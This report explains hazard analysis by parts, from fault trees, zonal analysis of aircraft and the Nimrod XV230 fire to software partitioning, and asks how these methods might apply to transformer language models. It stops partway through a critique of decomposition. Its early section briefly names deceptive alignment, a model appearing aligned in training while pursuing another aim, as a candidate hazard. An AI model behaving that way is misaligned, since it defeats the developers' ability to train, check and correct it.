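# Physical locality, distributed representation and the division of a system into parts for safety analysis

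## Hazards, safety cases and trained networks: the background

In hazard analysis, safety engineers work out in advance how a system could cause harm. They usually examine the system one piece at a time. In a chemical plant, for example, an engineer can point at a pump and ask what happens if it leaks. The pump is in a known place, it can fail in fairly few ways, and the drawings show which pipes, cables and floors a leak would reach. The engineer repeats this for each piece of equipment and combines the answers into a judgement about the plant.

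A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted until the program predicts text well. An engineer asking the matching question about such a model could replace the pump with a layer, a single artificial neuron, a pattern of activity across many neurons, or a behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests. Each choice divides the model into different parts.

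### Hazard, failure, subsystem and interface

Safety engineers define "hazard" in slightly different ways. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, follows the international guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines a hazard as any potential source of harm. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) defines it as a real or potential condition that could lead to unplanned death, injury or damage. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a newer method of hazard analysis, is more exact because it separates the system from its surroundings. It defines a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions of those surroundings.

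Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers can't control. The engineers can control the release, so the release is the hazard. Leveson and Thomas also don't count a state as a hazard if the system needs it to do its job. An aircraft in flight could crash, but being in flight is not a hazard, because nobody wants to prevent it.

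A failure is narrower than a hazard and occurs when a part stops doing what its specification requires. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts against listing a hydraulic leak or a brake failure as a hazard, because each is only a possible cause of one. In the chemical plant, the leaking pump is a failure, flammable vapour collecting near a hot surface is a hazard, and a burned worker is the harm.

A subsystem is a part that an analyst treats as a system in its own right. A submarine has a propulsion system, a navigation system and a hull, and each has parts of its own. The analyst has to stop dividing somewhere, and often stops at the level for which failure data exist, such as individual pumps and valves.

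An interface is a listed place or channel through which one part of a system affects another, such as a pipe, a data cable or a shared power supply. The Department of Defense requires hazard analysts to cover interfaces, including those between equipment and its users, and lists subsystem hazard analysis and system hazard analysis as separate tasks. In what this report calls analysis by parts, engineers study the hazards of each part and each interface, then combine the results into a claim about the whole system. This method is sound only if the parts cover the whole system, interact only through known and bounded interfaces, behave in the system as they did when studied, and remain valid divisions after expected changes.

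Feakins and colleagues write that it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers of language models should identify. Their worked example uses two: a model's capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training while pursuing a different aim. They also ask whether a wrongly specified goal is a hazard wherever it occurs, or only once the foreseeable damage passes some threshold, such as billions of dollars.

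### From the part up, and from the harm down

Two methods dominate everyday hazard analysis, and they run in opposite directions.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's parts. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes four steps: the analyst sets the scope, lists the ways each component can fail, works out the causes and effects of each failure, and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The results go in a table, where a row for the pump might list a leaking seal as the failure, wear as the cause, and solvent on the floor and loss of flow as the effects. Analysts usually multiply the three scores into a "risk priority number" and deal with the highest numbers first. If the leak scores 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection,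 each out of 10, its number is 108.

Fault tree analysis works backward from a harm to its possible causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set it out for the US nuclear regulator. According to NASA's update of that manual, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the analyst picks an undesired "top event" and deduces what could bring it about. The analyst then does the same for each cause, joining causes by AND where all of them must occur and by OR where one is enough, until the branches end in "basic events" that need no further explanation.

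A small tree in Lunt, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, has as its top event a fire protection system that does not respond to a fire. Either the detection fails or the water deluge fails. Detection fails if the smoke detector and the heat detector both miss the fire; the deluge fails if the pump does not start or the nozzles are blocked. From such a tree the analyst reads off the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. There are three here: the pump alone, the nozzles alone, and the two detectors together. If the basic events are rare and independent, the probability of the top event is close to

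P(top) ≈ P(pump) + P(nozzles) + P(smoke) × P(heat).

If the pump has a 1% chance of failure, the nozzles 0.2% and each detector 5%, the sum is 1.45%. The last term multiplies the two detectors' chances of failure, which assumes that they fail independently. If both detectors draw power from one supply, the true figure could be much higher.

The basic events at the bottom of the tree have to be specific. The University of Nottingham's *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* gives "pump fails to start" and "valve fails closed" as typical examples. Each names a piece of equipment and its failure mode, and the guide advises analysts to avoid events that leave out the mode.

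### Safety cases

Analyses of this kind feed into a safety case, which is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. This standard definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, which repeats it in its guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS Online, 2024). Under that guidance, project teams should integrate or reconcile any subsystem safety cases with the case for the whole system, partly to show that somebody has dealt with the interfaces.

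UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, applies the ministry's definition of a safety case to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example whose top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The two supporting sub-claims are that the model, even without safeguards, would give no real help to people carrying out conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. This argument divides the problem by type of attack, and neither sub-claim concerns a part of the network.

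Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confidence in the components of such an argument affects confidence in the whole. For a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). The calculation assumes that the components are independent, the same assumption made for the detectors in the fire protection tree.

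### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The account below follows *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally.

A transformer processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from the weights and a particular input, so they vary with the text.

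The computation begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is typically in the thousands. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of these computes an update and adds it to the vector:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the vector entering the layer and h_next the vector leaving it. (Transformers also rescale the vector at some points, which the formulas leave out.) Because every step is an addition, the vector after the last layer equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention modules and all the MLPs. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It is the shared channel between layers, so a component in layer 3 can affect a component in layer 20 only by adding something to the stream, which the later component takes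 in along with everything else that has accumulated there.

An attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions in the text. A head computes a "query" vector for the current position, and a "key" and a "value" vector for each position it can draw on. The better the query matches a key, the larger the weight on that position's value. The head takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. In "The ferry left early because it was full", a head might bring information about "ferry" to the position of "it".

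The MLP works on each position separately, by the formula

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) is a neuron. One row of W₁ determines which patterns in the stream make that neuron active, and one column of W₂ determines what it adds to the stream when it is.

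### Training, fine-tuning and ablation

Developers do not write the weights by hand. They start from random values and use gradient descent. The procedure runs the network on a batch of text and computes a loss, which is high when the network gave low probability to the tokens that actually came next. It then computes the gradient, which shows for every weight how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

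θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this a very large number of times. The loss depends only on the network's output, so nothing in the formula assigns a task to any particular layer, head or neuron.

Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already been through this process, usually on a much smaller and more specific set of examples. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, to make a network refuse certain requests, or to improve it at one kind of work. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change.

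Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. The rank of the correction measures how many independent patterns it contains, and it cannot exceed the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. A rank-one correction is a single column multiplied by a single row. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Although the developer trains fewer numbers, the product BA is still a full-sized matrix, and adding it generally changes every entry of W.

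In ablation, a researcher removes or zeroes part of a trained network and measures how the output changes. The part may be a head, a neuron, a set of weights or a direction in the residual stream. To ablate a direction, the researcher subtracts from each vector its component along that direction. Some researchers replace an activation with its average over many inputs instead of zero, because zero may never occur there in normal operation. Barez and colleagues mention the "hydra effect", in which other components compensate for the one removed, so a small change in output does not prove that the removed component contributed nothing.

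### Parts of the architecture and parts by function

Leveson and Thomas divide an aircraft both into physical components, such as engines, wings and fuselage, and into functional ones, such as propulsion, navigation and braking. In traditional analysis, engineers assume that the mapping between the two lists is direct and known. This is reasonable for an engine, because its designers built it to provide propulsion and documented how much.

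Layers and heads belong to the first kind of list. The developer chooses how many there are and how they connect before training starts, and training then determines what they do. Barez and colleagues describe a broad division of labour in which attention modules mainly move and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations.) This division distinguishes kinds of operation but doesn't identify which components produce a given behaviour.

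Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be the model's only representation of refusal, which may be spread in a complicated way over many layers and components. Single neurons are also unreliable units of analysis, since many respond to several unrelated concepts. This is partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

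Failure is also hard to define for a part of a trained network. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) points out that in conventional engineering each component has a written specification, whereas the specification for a component built by machine learning is a set of training examples. Those examples describe what the whole network should do but not what each attention head should do, so an analyst who wrote "head 7 in layer 12 fails" at the bottom of a fault tree would have named a part without identifying a failure mode.

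Researchers therefore look for functional parts after training. One common kind is a circuit. A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that together contribute to a particular behaviour. Most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one specific token. Barez and colleagues report that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to explain in this way.

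## How physical locality lets engineers divide a machine and its hazards

Solvent from a leaking pump can't reach a valve in another building, so an engineer studying the pump can ignore most of the chemical plant. Physical locality means that one object influences another by touching it, through a medium such as air or water, or along a connection such as a pipe, shaft or cable, and that the influence usually weakens with distance. The radiant heat from a small fire, for example, falls to about a quarter when the distance doubles. Pipes and cables carry influence much further with little loss, but only to the places where they run.

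Locality reduces the number of interactions engineers have to check. A machine with 1,000 components has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of components, and any pair could in principle interact dangerously. If each component interacts with only six neighbours, there are only 1,000 × 6 / 2 = 3,000 interacting pairs. At ten minutes a pair, one engineer working 2,000 hours a year would need about 42 years to check every pair, but only three months to check the interacting ones. The difference grows with the size of the machine. With 10,000 components, there are about 50 million pairs but only 30,000 pairs of neighbours.

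To save that time, the engineer has to know which 3,000 pairs interact. If those pairs were scattered at random among the 499,500, an engineer without a list would still have to check every pair. In a machine with a fixed layout, the engineer can get most of the list from the drawings and the rest by looking at the machine.

### Near-decomposable systems

The parts of most machines interact at least a little, and the engineer needs to know when it is safe to ignore those interactions. The economists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando worked out the mathematics of this problem in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), and Simon applied the idea to physical, biological and social systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system near-decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak. Simon was wary of comparing systems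 from such different fields. In *The Architect of Complexity*, an introduction to the 1962 paper, Levin quotes its warning that analogies can mislead when the similarities are superficial.

Reinstaller (2011), in *The Modularity of Technology and Organisations*, illustrates the idea with a production process of twelve tasks in four groups of three. The first task affects both of the others in its group, and both affect it. Outside the group, it affects only two tasks, and only one affects it. Such grouping can reduce the number of states an analyst has to study. Twelve components that can each be in one of two states have 2¹² = 4,096 joint states. If the four groups were independent, an analyst could study the eight states of each group separately, for a total of 32. With weak links between the groups, the shorter study is only approximately right, and the size of the error depends on how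 strong the links are and how much time passes.

Consider four identical metal units that exchange heat. Units 1 and 2 exchange it at a rate of 1 per minute, as do units 3 and 4. The links between units 1 and 3 and between units 2 and 4 are a hundred times weaker, at 0.01 per minute. The temperature of unit 1 then follows

dT₁/dt = 1 × (T₂ − T₁) + 0.01 × (T₃ − T₁)

and the other three equations have the same form. Inside a pair, the hotter unit cools while the colder one warms, so the difference between them shrinks at a rate of about 2 per minute. To compare the pairs, let A be the average temperature of units 1 and 2, and B the average of units 3 and 4. Heat that moves inside a pair does not change that pair's average, so only the weak links remain in the equation:

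d(A − B)/dt = −0.02 × (A − B)

The difference inside a pair halves about every 21 seconds, and the difference between the pairs halves about every 35 minutes.

Suppose the units start at 100, 60, 20 and 20 degrees. After three minutes, units 1 and 2 are within about 0.1 degrees of each other, at roughly 78.3 degrees. An engineer who ignored the second pair would have predicted 80 degrees, an error of less than two degrees, so over short times the engineer can study each pair alone. After an hour the pairs average 59 and 41 degrees, and the prediction of 80 is about 21 degrees too high. The engineer can still simplify the problem at that timescale by treating each pair as a single unit with one temperature, because the differences inside the pairs have vanished. Simon concluded that in near-decomposable systems generally, the parts behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long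 run each part depends on the others only through their overall state.

A weak link can still matter a great deal for safety. Suppose units 3 and 4 contain a chemical that becomes unstable at 30 degrees. Heat crossing the weak links takes the pair past 30 degrees after about 20 minutes, but an engineer who studied the pair alone would expect it to stay at 20 degrees. An engineer who knew about the links and their rate could have calculated the rise in advance.

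Reinstaller distinguishes near-decomposable systems from modular ones. Both have weakly connected parts, but a modular system also has design rules that fix which modules interact and through which standard interfaces, so an engineer can replace one module without disturbing the rest. Where no one has written such rules, an analyst has to discover the connections.

### Zonal hazard analysis

A failure can create a new interaction between parts. A fuel pipe and a hot duct half a metre apart barely affect each other until the pipe leaks. A functional diagram, which shows what each system supplies to the others, may have no line between the fuel system and the hot-air system.

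Engineers therefore also analyse a machine by location. ASEMS Online's *Zonal Hazard Analysis*, a page of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, describes the method as a way to examine functionally unrelated systems that are close together, such as an electrical junction box below a water pipe. *A Zonal Safety Analysis Methodology for Preliminary Aircraft Systems and Structural Design* (Chen and Fielding, 2018) reports that aviation safety engineers used to work mainly from system schematics, which could not show how the physical installation might undermine the independence of two items.

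Jones and Wilson (2016) give the fullest account of the procedure in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, written at the defence company QinetiQ for the British government's defence laboratory. They define a zonal hazard as an unsafe interaction within a defined zone, between one system and another system or structure, that arises from their relative positions. A zonal hazard cause is an event or property without which the hazard could not exist.

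On one aircraft, for example, they found a joint in a fuel line close to a valve that carried hot air from the engines. They estimated that the valve's surface could get hot enough to ignite any fuel that leaked from the joint. The valve was supposed to be hot, so an analyst who listed only the ways it could fail would have had no reason to mention its temperature.

In the preparation stage that Jones and Wilson describe, the team divides the aircraft into zones, normally the ones mechanics already use, and merges neighbouring zones that have no physical barrier between them. For each zone, the team lists the systems and components, the failures that could affect something nearby, and conditions such as temperatures and voltages. It then chooses aircraft that represent the fleet, preferably ones not recently cleaned, because cleaning removes traces of leaks.

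Next comes the survey, in which inspectors take off access panels and examine each zone with a lamp, a mirror and a camera. A zone that contains only structure takes about half an hour, and a crowded one takes up to eight hours. The inspectors work through a checklist but treat it as a prompt, and they consider interactions among all the pipes, wires and equipment as well as the major systems. They inspect both wings, because zones that look like mirror images rarely are. If a zone has moving parts, such as landing gear, they may need to inspect it at several stages of the movement.

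After surveying the individual zones, the team looks for cross-zonal hazards, in which a cause starts in one zone and the dangerous interaction happens in another. Comparing every cause in each zone with every system in every other zone would again produce too many pairs. The analysts narrow the search by considering how far apart two zones are, what lies between them, and what the initiating event could send across, such as fast-moving debris. They record these decisions as assumptions. Jones and Wilson also recommend treating the aircraft's outer surface as a separate zone, because fluid that leaves one part of the aircraft can run along the skin and reach equipment elsewhere.

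Finally, the team estimates the risk of each hazard. It writes out an accident sequence, including the causes and any distance or barrier that affects how one leads to the next. It estimates the probabilities from maintenance records and incident reports, adjusts them after talking to the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and combines them with the severity of the accident. The team then enters the results in the aircraft's hazard log. The records are often not specific enough, since they may show how often a type of joint leaks across the fleet but not how often it leaks in the zone where a leak would meet a hot surface.

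### Why functional fault trees can understate risk

Analysts usually build fault trees from functional models, and Jones and Wilson warn that these models often represent systems as independent when their positions make them dependent. A zonal hazard is a type of common cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards that an analyst had counted as separate.

Running redundant parts through the same place can greatly raise the chance of losing them all. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic lines, either of which is enough to control it, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in an hour of flight. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. Now suppose both lines pass through the same bay, and there is a 1 in a million chance per hour of a fire there that destroys both. The chance of losing both lines rises about a hundredfold, to slightly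 more than 1 in a million. Jones and Wilson give 1 in a million per flying hour as the design target for the loss of a UK military aircraft from all technical causes together, so the fire risk in this bay alone would equal the target.

Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt (2014), in *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis*, describe how the Swedish aircraft maker Saab checks for this problem. Its engineers turn each relevant AND gate in a fault tree, where several failures must coincide, into a testable statement, such as "no single failure should cause loss of landing steering and landing braking". They combine this with a zonal analysis. On one design they found that the pipes of supposedly separate hydraulic subsystems ran through the same clamping point, so they rerouted the pipes. They also found batteries too near the fuel pipes and a fuel tank's venting tube running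 parallel to a hot-air tube.

Saab originally carried out zonal analysis on a finished prototype, where inspectors had trouble seeing into cramped spaces and corrections were expensive. It now starts with a three-dimensional computer model. Chen and Fielding tried the method even earlier in design, on a NASA concept for an airliner with liquid hydrogen tanks. They had few detailed drawings and no list of component failures, yet they recorded 56 safety findings and rated 17 of them high or extremely high risk. The ratings were qualitative and had not been tested in flight. Even so, engineers can find many zonal hazards from little more than a layout and what they know about the contents of each system.

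### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

In the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had collected in a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay and that a hot-air duct had ignited it. The fuel most probably came from an overflow during refuelling, or otherwise from a leaking coupling in the bay. The duct let the crew restart an engine in flight with hot air from another. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, it ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of the bay, where fuel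 could pool. In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave gave the temperature of the hot-air pipes as 400 degrees.

The danger had built up over two decades. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969. Its successor company added an air-conditioning pack to the system in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. An engineer who considered only what the refuelling equipment did would have had little reason to think about an engine-starting duct, but could have seen the duct and the fuel pipes together by looking into the bay.

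The Ministry of Defence commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod, which BAE Systems and the ministry's project team drew up between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was among them. The project team later rated it "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that George Baber, who led that team, said the hazard analysis had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

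Other evidence was available from another Nimrod, on which a hot-air duct had ruptured in November 2004. In a chapter called *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, *The Nimrod Review* also criticises the aircraft's managers for failing to monitor trends in leaks or analyse earlier duct failures. Haddon-Cave linked these lapses to budget cuts and repeated reorganisation. In the 2017 speech he added that the safety case had not dealt with the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay, and that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years.

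Haddon-Cave judged that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This judgement is counterfactual, but the facts support it well. The fuel and the heat were in one small compartment, the physics was simple, and the hazard already had a number. Locality had made the hazard easy to find, but it could not ensure that anyone assessed it properly.

Jones and Wilson later used the review's criticisms of the Nimrod's zonal analysis to inform their guidance. They want the people who survey the aircraft to also assess the risks, and to record the aircraft's actual condition, including torn insulation. They tell analysts to challenge any claim that a fire detection or suppression system will work, and to be very cautious about applying general failure rates to an old aircraft. Their employer, QinetiQ, was one of the organisations Haddon-Cave had criticised. He faulted it for signing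 off work that its staff had not read.

### Influences that do not follow distance

Some physical influences are hard to predict from a floor plan. Vibration travels through a structure and can shake a distant part harder than a near one if the distant part resonates. Radio waves from a transmitter cross air gaps and induce currents in cables, which carry the disturbance further, an effect called electromagnetic interference. ASEMS Online includes vibration and radiation among the matters a zonal analysis should address, and gives the position of an aerial on a ship's mast as one example.

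Shared supplies are another exception. Two instruments at opposite ends of an aircraft can depend on the same power supply, just as two fire detectors can. Wiring causes trouble even for analysts who work by zone, because two wires that are supposed to be well separated may run through different zones with only a thin wall between them. Johansson and colleagues report that Saab's engineers once treated the whole aircraft as a single zone to follow its wires.

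Engineers can deal with most of these cases by using several maps of the same machine, such as maps of its layout, its wiring, and its air and hydraulic supplies. Parts that are far apart on one map may be neighbours on another. The method still works as long as engineers can list the paths through which one part can affect another.

Two components of the same design can fail in the same way even if nothing connects them. Saab's engineers wanted to verify that no single failure could disable both the manual and the automatic activation of an emergency battery. They found no common item in the two chains of equipment, but two circuit breakers used the same technology and came from the same manufacturer, so one manufacturing error could affect both. The engineers accepted the design because the supplier's analysis covered such defects and the failure rates met the requirements. This is a weaker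 safeguard than moving two pipes apart, because a low failure rate for each breaker does not show how often both would fail together.

Computers are even harder to analyze. Jones and Wilson think analysts can predict how a fuel valve might fail and how that would affect its surroundings, but that such predictions are unlikely to be feasible for integrated modular avionics, in which several aircraft functions share the same computing hardware.

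### The four conditions for analysis by parts

Zonal analysis shows why analysis by parts needs each of its four conditions, and how each can fail in practice.

The parts must together cover the whole machine. Jones and Wilson's inspectors record every area they could not see and every component missing on the day, and they reassess the zone once the missing component is in place. They also count an aircraft's outer skin as a zone, because even after a perfect survey of the interior zones, analysts could not rule out a fire that began when leaked fuel ran along the fuselage to an external light.

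The parts must also interact only through known and bounded interfaces. Zones do affect one another, but analysts can tolerate this if they know the route and can limit what passes along it. A bulkhead between two bays is useful when an engineer can say which fluids, fragments and temperatures it will stop. In the example of the four metal units, the weak links were harmless because the engineer knew how fast heat flowed through them and could work out that 20 minutes remained, but the same flow would have been dangerous if the engineer had not known the links existed.

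Each part must behave in the whole as it did when engineers studied it. ASEMS Online notes that a system with a fairly low risk rating on its own may create new hazards when installed beside another. A fuel tank, for instance, raises some safety concerns anywhere, but more serious ones directly beneath a flight deck. Saab's engineers found a similar problem in a design that routed cooling pipes through the fuel tanks. A small coolant leak would be a minor fault in many places, but there it could contaminate the fuel and stop the engine. Parts can also stop meeting this condition as a machine ages. Two hydraulic pipes may have the required gap between them at inspection, but damage or careless maintenance can later bring them closer until they rub and leak.

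Finally, the division must remain valid through expected changes. According to Jones and Wilson, modifications, heavier loads, new operating environments, different kinds of flight and new maintenance policies can all invalidate an earlier analysis. Engineers sometimes reassess only the zone they have modified. In many of the reassessments Jones and Wilson had seen, nobody had checked whether the new equipment could affect systems outside that zone. The Nimrod's refuelling equipment was a change of this kind, because it gave fuel a new way to reach a duct that had been in place for about twenty years. When an aircraft has a sound earlier analysis and good records of later changes, Jones and Wilson allow engineers to study only the differences. For an old aircraft with many modifications and missing design records, they recommend surveying the whole aircraft again.

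## Analysis by parts where space gives no separation: software and control structures

Distance gives no protection inside a computer, because any instruction in a running program can write to any location in memory unless something prevents it. Suppose a display program reserves space for 256 characters and then receives 300. The extra 44 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which might be the autopilot's altitude setting, and a visual inspection of the computer would not reveal the fault.

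Engineers nevertheless analyse software hazards part by part. To do so, they first have to build the separation that physical layout doesn't provide.

### Memory and time partitioning in avionics

Aircraft makers used to avoid the problem by giving each function its own computer. A faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system, but it couldn't overwrite that system's memory or take its processing time. Rushby (1999) points out in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* that this arrangement is expensive. The major functions of a large airliner could use as many as 50 processors, each needing space, power, cooling and maintenance. Manufacturers therefore began to move to integrated modular avionics, in which functions share computers.

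Rushby proposes as a "gold standard" that a shared computer should keep faults from spreading between functions as effectively as if each function had its own processor and dedicated communication lines. Each function gets a partition, a protected share of the computer. Spatial partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing another's code or private data, or commanding its devices. Temporal partitioning prevents that software from affecting the service another partition gets from shared resources, including when the other partition gets the processor and for how long.

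A circuit called a memory management unit usually enforces the spatial rule by checking each memory access against a table of permitted addresses. Only the kernel, a small privileged program, can change the table. If the display program tries to write into the autopilot's partition, the circuit blocks the write. When the kernel switches partitions, it saves the contents of the processor's registers and later restores them, so the suspended software continues from where it stopped.

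For timing, many avionics computers follow ARINC 653, an industry standard that gives each partition fixed windows in a repeating schedule. In a 100-millisecond cycle, the autopilot might get 40 milliseconds, flight management 30 and the display 10, with 20 to spare. If the display program enters an endless loop, it uses up only its own 10 milliseconds, and the kernel starts the next partition on time.

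Partitioning also makes separate testing meaningful. Rushby restates the gold standard as a requirement that software in one partition be unaffected by software in the others. A developer can then test the autopilot with the other partitions empty and expect it to behave the same way when they are full. This is the condition that a part must behave in the whole as it did when engineers studied it alone. Rushby adds that the requirement needs refinement for partitions that exchange data on purpose, as most do.

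Engineers still have to show that a particular computer meets the requirement. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, quotes a warning that compliance with ARINC 653 does not assure robust partitioning. Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence. *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* expresses the requirements in formal logic and applies them to three candidate designs.

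### Couplings that survive partitioning

Two programs can interfere without touching each other's data. Programs running on different cores of a processor may share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Suppose a program takes 8 milliseconds when it runs alone and must finish within 10. If a second program fills the cache with its own data, the first may have to fetch 30,000 items from slower memory, at an extra 100 nanoseconds each. That adds 3 milliseconds, and the program misses its deadline. The memory management unit doesn't prevent this, because both programs access only memory they are allowed to use.

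*Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines an interference channel as a property of the computer that may cause such effects. The FAA asks developers to identify the channels, verify that their countermeasures work, and show that the programs have enough time when all are running. It prefers tests on the actual processor in its final configuration, because the interference passes through proprietary mechanisms that a simulation may not reproduce. The guidance does not cover simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several streams of instructions at once. The FAA considers current knowledge of that feature insufficient.

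Rushby notes in his slides *Compositional Certification* that programs can also interact through the machine they control. His 1999 report describes airliners in which the autothrottle controls speed through engine thrust, while the autopilot, on a separate computer, controls the flight path through the pitch of the nose. A change in thrust also alters the flight path, and a change in pitch also alters the speed, so each system keeps disturbing the other, especially in turbulence. Rushby blames the artificial separation of such functions for some of the confusing autopilot modes that have contributed to crashes. The tasks still affected each other despite running on separate computers, and better coordination would have been safer.

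### Freedom from interference in cars

Car makers face the same problem under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Freedom from interference means that no failure that could breach a safety requirement spreads from one element to another. The relation has a direction. An illustration reproduced in TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) shows that the test for any pair of elements is whether a failure of the second could cause the first to fail. For example, a brake controller needs protection from the radio, which may not need any in return.

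ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, the strictest. According to AUTOSAR (2024), an industry partnership that publishes a common software architecture for cars, developers who run software with different ratings on one computer must either build all of it to the highest of those ratings or ensure that the lower-rated software can't interfere with the higher-rated software. ISO 26262 sorts this interference into three classes: memory, timing and execution, and exchange of information.

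To protect memory, AUTOSAR's operating system places groups of software components in separate partitions. A memory protection unit blocks forbidden accesses and raises an alarm. Components within one partition can still corrupt each other's data. In some designs, the unit checks only accesses by its own core, so another core, or a device that copies data without using the core, can bypass it.

Timing and execution faults include a task that monopolises the processor and two tasks that wait for each other forever. The operating system limits how long a task may run, how long it may lock a shared resource and how often it may start. It enforces these limits instead of deadlines because a missed deadline doesn't show which task caused the delay. A separate watchdog program checks whether tasks reach set checkpoints at the right rate and in the right order, and it can restart the computer if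 they don't. One check measures the time between two checkpoints, but only once the task reaches the second, so engineers need another check to detect a task that stalls in between.

Messages can get lost, repeated, delayed, corrupted or sent to the wrong place. To detect these faults, the sender attaches a counter and a checksum, and the receiver verifies both. The checksum is a short number calculated from the message and an identifier that only the intended sender and receiver know. In one AUTOSAR scheme the identifier has 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values, but the checksum has only 8 bits, which allows 256. Many identifiers therefore produce the same checksum, and a receiver could accept a misdirected message if its counter and length also matched what the receiver expected. Engineers can prevent this by choosing identifiers that produce different checksums, but then they can use at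 most 255.

Software elements can fail together even with complete freedom from interference, because two copies of a program can share a bug, just as Saab's two circuit breakers could share a manufacturing error. Part 9 of the standard (ISO, 2018) therefore covers the analysis of dependent failures as well as the criteria for letting elements coexist.

### Leveson's criticism of decomposition

A message can arrive on time, uncorrupted and at the right address, and still cause an accident. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) distinguishes interactions along unforeseen paths from unexpected behaviour along known paths. Partitioning can remove unforeseen paths, but it does not make the intended communication safe.

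Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes a broader objection to what she calls analytic decomposition. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas list the assumptions that traditional hazard analysis makes:

- Each component operates independently.
- Components act the same alone as they do in the whole system.
- Components and events are not subject to feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
- Analysts can examine interactions in pairs and combine the results.

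The assumption about pairs can fail, for example when three programs each need 40% of a data link's capacity. Any two of them fit, but all three together need 120%.

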